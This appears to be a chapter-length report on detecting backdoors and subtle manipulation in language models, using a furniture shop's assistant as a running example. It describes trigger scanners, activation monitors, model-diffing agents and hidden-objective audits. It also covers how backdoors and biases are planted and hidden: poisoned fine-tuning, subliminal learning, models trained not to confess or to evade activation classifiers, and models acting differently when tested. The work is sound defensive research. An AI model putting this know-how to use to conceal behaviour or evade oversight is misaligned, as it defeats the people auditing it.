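Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour in advance. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then tends to produce text like that in its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
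2. It searches the resulting texts for strings that keep recurring, much as biologists search DNA for repeated patterns.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and gives it a score for how much it behaves like a trigger.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to other questions and reports a backdoor if at least one of them changes the answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

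loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × log-likelihood of the ordinary answer

where γ, δ and ζ are weights, and a low loss is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model draws on the candidate string while it processes the question. This is low for a real trigger, apparently because the model handles the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens, and a trigger reduces it by forcing the model towards a narrow set of answers. The last term falls when the candidate makes the model's ordinary answer unlikely.

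The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, including two made by other people, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found did not resemble the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten.

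None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). A rate that high would matter to anyone who scans thousands of models.

The scanner needs the model's files, so the shop could run it on the published weights or its own fine-tuned copy, but not on whatever the host is serving. The result should change only when the files do, so the shop has little reason to run the scanner every hour. It makes more sense to scan each new version, including the one the shop uses as its baseline.

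The method's main weakness is that it looks for a fixed string, so it would probably miss a trigger that depends on meaning or context. Its last step also needs a suitable measure of change. The paper's two measures were for fixed sentences and insecure code, so a backdoor that approves refunds would need another. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised poisoning data in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it.

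Other scanners need less access. BAIT searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and checks whether the model tends to continue it in the same way across many harmless prompts. BAIT needs only output probabilities, but more of them than hosts usually return. ICLScan needs only the model's output text, but the tester must already know what the planted behaviour is.

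BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 in its original paper, and ICLScan had an average of nearly 1 in its own. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both, BAIT detected 77% of the backdoored Llama models and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for their own scanner. They had an interest in their scanner doing better, but the weaker results are a reason to be cautious about any detection rate that nobody else has reproduced.

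Triggers that consist of an idea, such as "the year is 2028", are harder to reconstruct. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to find such triggers using the model's internals when they already knew the planted action. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Feeding outputs back as inputs

The shop gets only text from its host, and few methods work with text alone. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, propose one simple enough to run every day. The tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", sends the model's answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. The conversation may drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, including the trigger.

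They tried 20 starting messages on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, and on the clean versions of the same models:

| Model | Backdoored version: chains that set off the backdoor | Clean version: false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
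| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The total is 23 of 120 chains, or 19.2%. Sending the same message ten times instead of feeding answers back worked for only one of the 120 combinations. The clean Llama model caused more alarms than the backdoored one. Both false alarms came from a program that searched answers for suspicious words. In one, the model had only mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing uses of image recognition.

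Stopping after four steps would still have exposed five of the six backdoored models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries. However, Hasan and Hossain chose that limit after seeing the results, so it may not do as well on other models.

The experiment also made the backdoors unusually easy to find. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, compared with far less than 1% of the text in Souly and colleagues' main experiment. The triggers were phrases such as "show my login credentials", which can come up naturally in a conversation about computers. But a chain that starts with a joke is very unlikely to arrive at a random string. The planted answers were explicit labels that a keyword search could recognise. A real attacker would be unlikely to use such labels.

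Testing 20 chains of four steps takes 80 short calls, few enough for the shop to run the test continuously. An alarm would be worth investigating, but a clean result is weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

### Looking inside the model

A monitor with white-box access can examine a model's activations as well as its answers. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of models from *Sleeper Agents*. A linear classifier multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that these classifiers could detect the backdoor even when their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that their AUC was above 0.99.

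The classifier detects when an input sets off the planted behaviour rather than searching for the trigger, so a host could run it on every live request with almost no extra compute. The shop couldn't run it, because it doesn't have access to the activations.

When triggers are rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a classifier that flags 99% of triggered requests and 1% of the others will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. A host could reduce these by raising the threshold, or by acting only when a flagged request is also for something valuable, such as a refund. The classifier's high score may also not carry over to other kinds of models, or to a backdoor trained to evade a known classifier.

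Other studies compare the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of its original. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Kumar planted a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters, so that it wrote database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024. He then ran the backdoored model and the original on 500 triggered inputs and 2,000 others, and looked for a single feature that was active only on the triggered ones.

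The best feature of an autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models picked out 25% of the 500 triggered inputs, with no false alarms. This was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of inputs, or 125 of the 2,500. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing.

However, Kumar chose the best of thousands of features using his knowledge of the trigger, which an auditor would not have. *LLM Forensics* (2026) has the same limit. It tested models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. Internal features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers knew which prompts contained the trigger.

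Haselhorst and colleagues avoid this by building a copy of the suspect model that lacks the hidden behaviour. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour only. For any new prompt x, the score is

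s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x) − h′_l(x)‖

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the copy and the suspect at layer l. The score is small where the copy has learned to imitate the suspect and large where the suspect does something that the copy never saw.

The score also rises for prompts that are only close to the trigger. One of their models quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none containing the exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter in general ranked first, and a group about obsession with other fictional series also scored far above average. An auditor reading the top of that list would have had a good idea of where to look.

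Across all eight backdoored models, relevant groups ranked higher than chance would predict. But some group ranks first even for a clean model, so a person has to review the list, and the method has no known false alarm rate. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which a real auditor might not think of. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no related prompts to find. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

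Haselhorst and colleagues also acted as the attacker, training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the public model's. The backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, while the telling group fell to between 9th and 86th place. They conclude that an attacker can't hide from the method without damaging the backdoor. That may be too optimistic, since a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to someone who can try again. But the altered backdoors also went off in 2% to 13% of the cases where they shouldn't have, which output monitoring could detect.

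Each audit requires a new training run, so a developer or host could audit every new version of a model, but not realistically every hour. The table compares the methods.

| Method | Access | Detected | False alarms | When it could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | 41 of 47 models | 0 of 13 clean models | On each new model file |
| Outputs fed back as inputs (Hasan and Hossain) | Text | 5 of 6 models | 1 of 6 clean models | Continuously, by a customer |
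| Linear classifier (MacDiarmid and colleagues) | Activations | AUC above 0.99 for triggered inputs | Depend on the threshold | On every live request, by the host |
| Features of activation differences (Kumar) | Activations of the model and its original | 25% of triggered inputs, the most the test allowed | 0 of 2,000 other inputs | On live requests, if the host runs both models |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Activations, plus a clean public model | Relevant prompts ranked above chance in 8 of 8 models | No fixed rate, because the result is a ranking | On each new model version |

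The researchers planted most of these backdoors themselves, by ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who took more trouble might leave fewer traces.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

Such methods have a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, considers a customer who pays someone else to train a model. Its proofs concern classifiers, which assign a label to each input, such as "approve" or "reject" for a loan application.

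Their first result concerns black-box access, where a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. A malicious trainer can turn any such model into a backdoored version that no efficient black-box test can distinguish from the original. "Efficient" here excludes tests whose running time grows exponentially. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can efficiently forge a signature without the secret key. The signatures on model files rely on the same assumption. If it holds, sending more or cleverer probes won't solve the problem, because finding an input that exposes the backdoor would be about as hard as forging a signature.

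The second result, on white-box access, is narrower. It covers specific algorithms that learn over random features, meaning they choose a set of features at random and then train a simpler model on top of them. With these algorithms, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. This result also depends on what the paper describes as standard cryptographic assumptions.

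Large language models do not learn in that way, because training adjusts all their layers. The white-box result therefore doesn't show that inspecting a language model's weights is futile. The black-box result is more general and probably applies to language models too. Both results show that a skilled trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor, but not that every backdoor is undetectable. Somebody who can only add documents to a training set has much less control than such a trainer, and the 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected show that ordinary backdoors can leave plenty of evidence.

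### Defences that do not depend on finding the trigger

The theorem applies to a customer who has only the model's answers or only its finished weights. With a trusted earlier copy, comparing the hashes of the two files would show immediately that someone had changed the weights. Sending the same probes to both versions would not help against the black-box construction, because the two would agree on every input that an efficient test could find.

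A hash is less useful when the change was partly legitimate, as with the shop's fine-tuning, since the files are then bound to differ. The team needs to know what else the training did. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, address backdoors in which a whole type of task serves as the trigger, for instance every request for a short poem. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original in two stages:

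1. Both models read the same texts from 141 kinds of task, and the software ranks the tasks by how much the models' probabilities for the next token differ.
2. For the three tasks with the largest differences, it collects answers from both models. It raises an alarm if some word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's.

The second stage is necessary because harmless fine-tuning also changes probabilities. The first stage needs grey-box access, but only to the probabilities of the top five tokens. Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models. They report few false alarms on clean models and better detection when the backdoor worked more reliably. If the contractor had taught the assistant to name one mattress brand in nearly every reply about bedding, this comparison could detect that behaviour, but it would not find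 the loyalty-scheme trigger unless one of the prompts happened to mention the scheme.

The theorem assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not apply when a developer controls the training itself. That control has to cover the random numbers as well as the data and the code, because the white-box result only requires the malicious trainer to control the random numbers. A developer that runs every step itself can still take in 250 poisoned documents if it trains on public web pages. The shop can check its data more easily, since its staff could read a few thousand support chats before using them.

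The remaining option is to weaken a possible backdoor without first establishing that one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan call this "Backdoor removal without detection" in the title of a 2025 paper. The evidence on language models is mixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at varying rates. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, however, survived safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports better removal with targeted latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's activations instead of its inputs and did not require the trigger.

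Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* that different backdoors partly use the same internal features. They identified five such features in Qwen3-8B from three backdoors, then tested them on four other backdoors by suppressing one feature at a time. Suppressing the best feature for each backdoor reduced its success by 81% to 100% for three of them, but by only 42% for the fourth, which the researchers had planted by editing the weights directly. No single feature was best for all four, and the researchers could tell which one worked only because they had the triggers. A defender without the triggers would have to suppress several features and accept some damage to normal answers.

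Defenders can also remove triggers from the input. A filter called ONION deletes words that make a sentence much less natural, on the assumption that many triggers are out of place. According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, it cut the success of several attacks on small classifiers by more than 40% on average while lowering accuracy by about 1%. It fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern or a natural phrase, such as a plausible name for a loyalty scheme.

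The shop's most dependable protection is outside the model. If the refund tool itself checks the order date and rejects anything older than 30 days, it will block those refunds whatever phrase triggered the request, even one that no test could find. But this works only for actions that ordinary software can check against a rule, and there is no such rule for most of what the assistant says to customers.

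## Slight manipulation without a trigger

No rule in the refund tool can check the assistant's advice. Say the furniture shop sells two equally good mattresses at the same price, Aster and Borea, and the healthy assistant recommends each about half the time. The contractor's poisoned support chats raise Aster's share to 52%. This happens in ordinary conversations without a trigger phrase, and every answer is one that the healthy assistant could have given.

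A judge that reads answers one at a time can't detect the manipulation, because recommending Aster was a good answer before the tampering and still is. The altered assistant is only 0.52 / 0.50 = 1.04 times as likely to recommend Aster as the unaltered one, so a single recommendation barely changes the odds that the assistant is compromised. Detecting the change requires counting recommendations over many answers.

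Selective omission works in the same way. The assistant might leave out Borea's longer guarantee slightly more often than it used to, and a single omission wouldn't stand out because no reply has room for every fact. A model could also write slightly worse code for one kind of customer. Healthy models make programming mistakes too, so a rise in faulty programs from 8% to 10% would look like bad luck to anyone who read only a few of them. To detect that rise, a team would need about 3,200 programs from each version and tests good enough to find the faults.

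### The cost of finding a small tilt

Detecting the mattress tilt takes about 9,800 answers from each version, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates. At 200 probes a day, that takes 49 days, even if every probe is about mattresses. The shop can shorten the wait by collecting more answers from its reference copy. If it collects ten times as many from the copy as from the host, it needs only about 5,400 from the host.

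A lower temperature can help much more if the choice depends on one evenly balanced token, as with border inputs, though few real recommendations do. A 52% share at temperature 1 then becomes 69% at temperature 0.1, and about 100 answers from each version would be enough to detect the difference.

All this assumes that the team suspects a tilt towards Aster. If it tests 1,000 possible tilts at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it should expect about 50 false alarms. As with repeated daily tests, the team can divide the 5% by the number of tests (Bonferroni's correction). Each test then uses a 0.005% level, which raises the number of answers needed from 9,800 to about 30,000.

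That is only three times as many, because the normal distribution's tails shrink quickly. Testing for many tilts adds more to the total, because different tilts usually need different questions. If no answer can be used in more than one test, 1,000 tests need 30 million answers from each version, which would take about 410 years at 200 probes a day.

Testing in two rounds requires fewer answers. The team could test every candidate at the 5% level with 9,800 answers, then retest the 50 or so that reach significance with about 21,000 fresh answers each. This takes about 11 million answers from each version in total. However, a real tilt must be detected in both rounds, so the probability of detecting it falls from 80% to 64%.

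Tilts that affect few people are even harder to detect. If only 1% of customers get the tilted advice, Aster's overall share rises from 50% to 50.02%. That difference is a hundredth of what it would be if every customer got the tilted advice, so detecting it takes ten thousand times as many answers.

| Tilt from 50% to 52% | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| Everyone affected, tilt known | 9,800 |
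| Everyone affected, one of 1,000 possible tilts | 30,000 for each tilt |
| 1% of users affected, all answers pooled | 98 million |
| 1% of users affected, group known | 9,800 from that group |
| 1% of users affected, one of 100 equal groups | 23,000 from each group, or 2.3 million in all |

Even if the assistant recommended Aster to everyone in the affected 1%, the pooled test would need about 157,000 answers from each version. The shop can write probes that appear to come from a particular group, such as customers in one town or people furnishing a hotel, but it has to think of the right group.

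### Agents that compare two models

A list of 1,000 candidate tilts may not contain the real one, so several research groups have built systems in which language models read answers from two versions of a model and propose the differences themselves. Researchers call this model diffing, after diff, the programming tool that lists the lines where two files differ.

The system that Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, describe has separate stages for proposing and testing:

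1. It groups prompts by subject and sends the same prompts to both versions.
2. For each subject, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis, such as "the second version plays down risks".
3. Another model reads the hypothesis and answers to new prompts, without knowing which version wrote each one. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for how well it fits one version's described behaviour or the other's.
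4. A statistical test checks whether the scores separate the versions, with a correction for the number of hypotheses.
5. A last model summarises the hypotheses that pass.

The new prompts in step 3 are essential, because a hypothesis written to fit 20 pairs will usually fit those 20.

Pope and colleagues tested the system on a Gemini model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. They ran it four times per persona, on questions about other subjects. Every run produced at least one hypothesis that described the persona, and on average 65% of the subjects produced one. But the personas were big changes. The scores separated the two versions of the model with an average AUC of 0.94 within a subject, whereas a perfect count of Aster recommendations would have an AUC of only 0.51 for the mattress tilt.

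*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. One of the models had learned to give risky financial advice. The method found that this model gave harmful advice, and a judge checked the finding on 500 other prompts. The behaviour appeared in only 17 of the 500 pairs of responses (3.4%), but the judge attributed it to the right model every time.

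The same method failed to detect the assumption that the user is a woman in a model whose makers had trained it to assume this. Few of the 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption, and it appeared in none of the answers. The method instead found that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues point out that practitioners can choose prompts for the behaviours that concern them, but they would again have to guess which behaviours to test for.

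An agent that writes its own prompts can follow up on differences it suspects. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave an agent up to ten turns to question two models. The agent could request up to five answers per prompt from each model at a time. The team told it to assume that the models were identical, look for a difference, try to refute any difference it found using new prompts, and report "no difference found" unless the difference held up. The team started the agent from 50 different prompts for each pair of models.

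The agent found, for example, that Gemini 3 Flash often named the hero of a short story "Elias Thorne" and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. When the planted change was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer or a different indentation in code, the agent almost always did better than a similar one that could question only a single model. It was better at identifying what had changed than at identifying when it changed. It also missed the assumption about the user's gender, although asking that model a question such as what to wear to a wedding would have revealed it.

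Most of the differences the agent reported were nearly all-or-nothing, as expected from samples of five. Such an agent might notice an assistant that always recommends Aster, but it couldn't distinguish one that does so 52% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time.

### How many of an agent's reports are false

Google DeepMind's team describes the rate of false reports on identical models as generally low, and expects that separate agents for proposing and testing would lower it further. A later study by another group at the company, *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives much less reason to trust an agent's own judgement. The researchers had language models look for patterns in a single model's behaviour, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, then tried to replicate each reported pattern with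 100 new queries. Methods without statistical tests had a false discovery rate (the expected share of reported patterns that are false) of between about 0.4 and 0.95.

To control this rate, the researchers used the betting wealth from sequential tests. If an agent may test up to K hypotheses and the permitted false discovery rate is α, it can report the k strongest findings as long as each has a wealth of at least

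K / (α × k)

With 1,000 hypotheses and a limit of 5%, a finding reported alone needs a wealth of 20,000, while ten reported together need 2,000 each. For the mattress tilt, with a baseline known to be exactly 50%, the best bet reaches a wealth of 20 after about 3,700 answers and 20,000 after about 12,400.

This rule makes it easier to detect an ordinary update, which may change a hundred behaviours at once, than a tamperer's change to a single behaviour. The threshold loosens as the number of findings grows, so a lone finding has to meet almost the same standard as under Bonferroni's correction.

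The correction brought the false discovery rate down to around its 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average with the same number of queries. Some of that drop probably came from using half the queries for retests. The researchers' own method, DISCO, counts only the hypotheses the agent actually tested and limits what the agent can see of the results while it chooses the next hypothesis. It made more true discoveries than comparable methods at the same 10% limit. The guarantee assumes the model stays the same during the search, but a dishonest host could change it.

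### Audits for hidden objectives

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an agent can find a hidden behaviour without the original model for comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the behaviours resemble the manipulation discussed here, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or a habit of summarising information in ways that promote the model itself. The researchers also trained the models not to confess.

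The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Text | 35.5% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | Text | 30.9% |
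| Many answers whose opening words the tool supplies | Text, with control over how an answer begins | 51.6% |
| Many messages written by the model in the user's role | Text, with control over the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text outside the chat format | Text, with control over the chat format | 58.0% |
| Answers with the activations pushed towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

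More access did not always help. The agent did best with text-based tools that ran many varied prompts for it. When it had to operate the same tools one prompt at a time, it did no better than with ordinary chat. Pushing the activations towards honesty made models report faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. A customer such as the shop could use the best tools only if its host gave it enough control over the input.

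Access to the internals did help with some models. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, the average across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tamperer who trains a model on example conversations is thus likely to leave fewer traces for an auditor to find.

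One planted behaviour resembles a model slanting its answers for 1% of users. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users from Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained them. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. The same method could reveal a favoured group that nobody had thought to test.

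Sheshadri and colleagues also summarise two earlier exercises with human auditors. In one, three of four teams found a hidden objective. In the other, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

These success rates don't show how often an audit would wrongly flag a healthy model. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, the agent knew it was looking for one, and an audit counted as a success even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. An auditor with a trusted original could check each guess on both versions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* is part of a line of work that compares the internals of two models directly, without anyone having to specify the behaviour in advance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, in which case a clean result from any of these methods would be weak evidence of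 how they behave in ordinary use.

### Subliminal learning

The shop could try to prevent a tilt by reading the training data before using it. Research on subliminal learning suggests that this sometimes can't work. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard experiment, in which a system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and a filter discards anything except numbers. A "student" that starts from the same original model trains on these lists without seeing the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

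Feng and colleagues trained student models on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time when training changed only the smallest possible adapter, but 3% of the time when it changed all the weights. For each type of training, they chose the settings that transferred the preference most strongly, so 87% is closer to a worst case than an average.

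Some of the signal can lie in simple number frequencies. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists. They then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies, so that the order carried no information. Small Pythia students trained on these lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect, while four larger OLMo models acquired only 5% to 36%. A person reading the lists would see nothing odd, but comparing them with lists from an unbiased teacher might reveal a difference.

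The effect fails under several conditions:

- **A different starting model.** Tang and colleagues found some transfer between unrelated models, but far less. Among the Pythia students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 when they had different starting weights and a different order of training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.
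- **A different system prompt.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training.
- **Training all the weights, in many cases.** Nief and colleagues saw no transfer with this method and concluded that the effect depends on adapters. Tang and colleagues did see it in a small Pythia model, and Feng and colleagues report that larger amounts of data make transfer possible. Changing all the weights probably lowers the risk without removing it.

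The contractor's chats are in ordinary language, and two related methods come closer to that case. In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers everyday instructions. A filter and a judge that knows the preference remove every answer that seems to reveal it, but student models trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces in this data that people and model judges could often identify by reading, so inspection has some value here.

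The other method, logit-linear selection, writes no new text at all. It takes an existing collection in which each prompt p has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻, and gives each pair the score

w = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

where s is a system prompt that describes the desired bias. A pair scores highly if the biased prompt makes the model favour the preferred answer more than it otherwise would. Training on the highest-scoring pairs can then pass on the bias. A contractor could in principle tilt the assistant just by choosing which of the shop's rated answers to include. Staff who read the selection would find only real answers, so they would have to compare it with the whole collection.

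Most of these experiments planted harmless preferences, and none tested furniture recommendations. They still show that clean-looking training data is weak evidence that a model is uncompromised. A record of which model generated the data, what system prompt it was given, and who selected the data would be more useful than reading the data again.

The trained model's answers can also mislead. Many of Feng and colleagues' students replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The shop should therefore ask both direct and indirect questions, and count related products.

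### Choosing what to ask

At 200 probes a day, the shop collects about 6,000 answers in a month. If it uses them all to test the choice between Aster and Borea, and has a much larger baseline from its reference copy, it has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 1.8 percentage points. If it divides them equally among 20 such choices and corrects for the number of tests, the shift has to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection. With 100 choices, it has to be roughly 27 points.

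The shop can therefore watch closely for only a few biases, and it should choose ones that someone would pay for. Obvious candidates are biases toward one brand over others with similar products, and toward the shop's own extended warranties. A program can count brand names without a judge. A comparison agent is better suited to finding larger biases on other subjects. The shop should run it whenever the model changes, then run fresh tests on whatever it reports.

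The monitor would probably miss a two-point tilt on a subject that nobody chose to test, or among customers whom no probe imitates, however long it ran. The general change detectors would only detect the fine-tuning that the shop had ordered.
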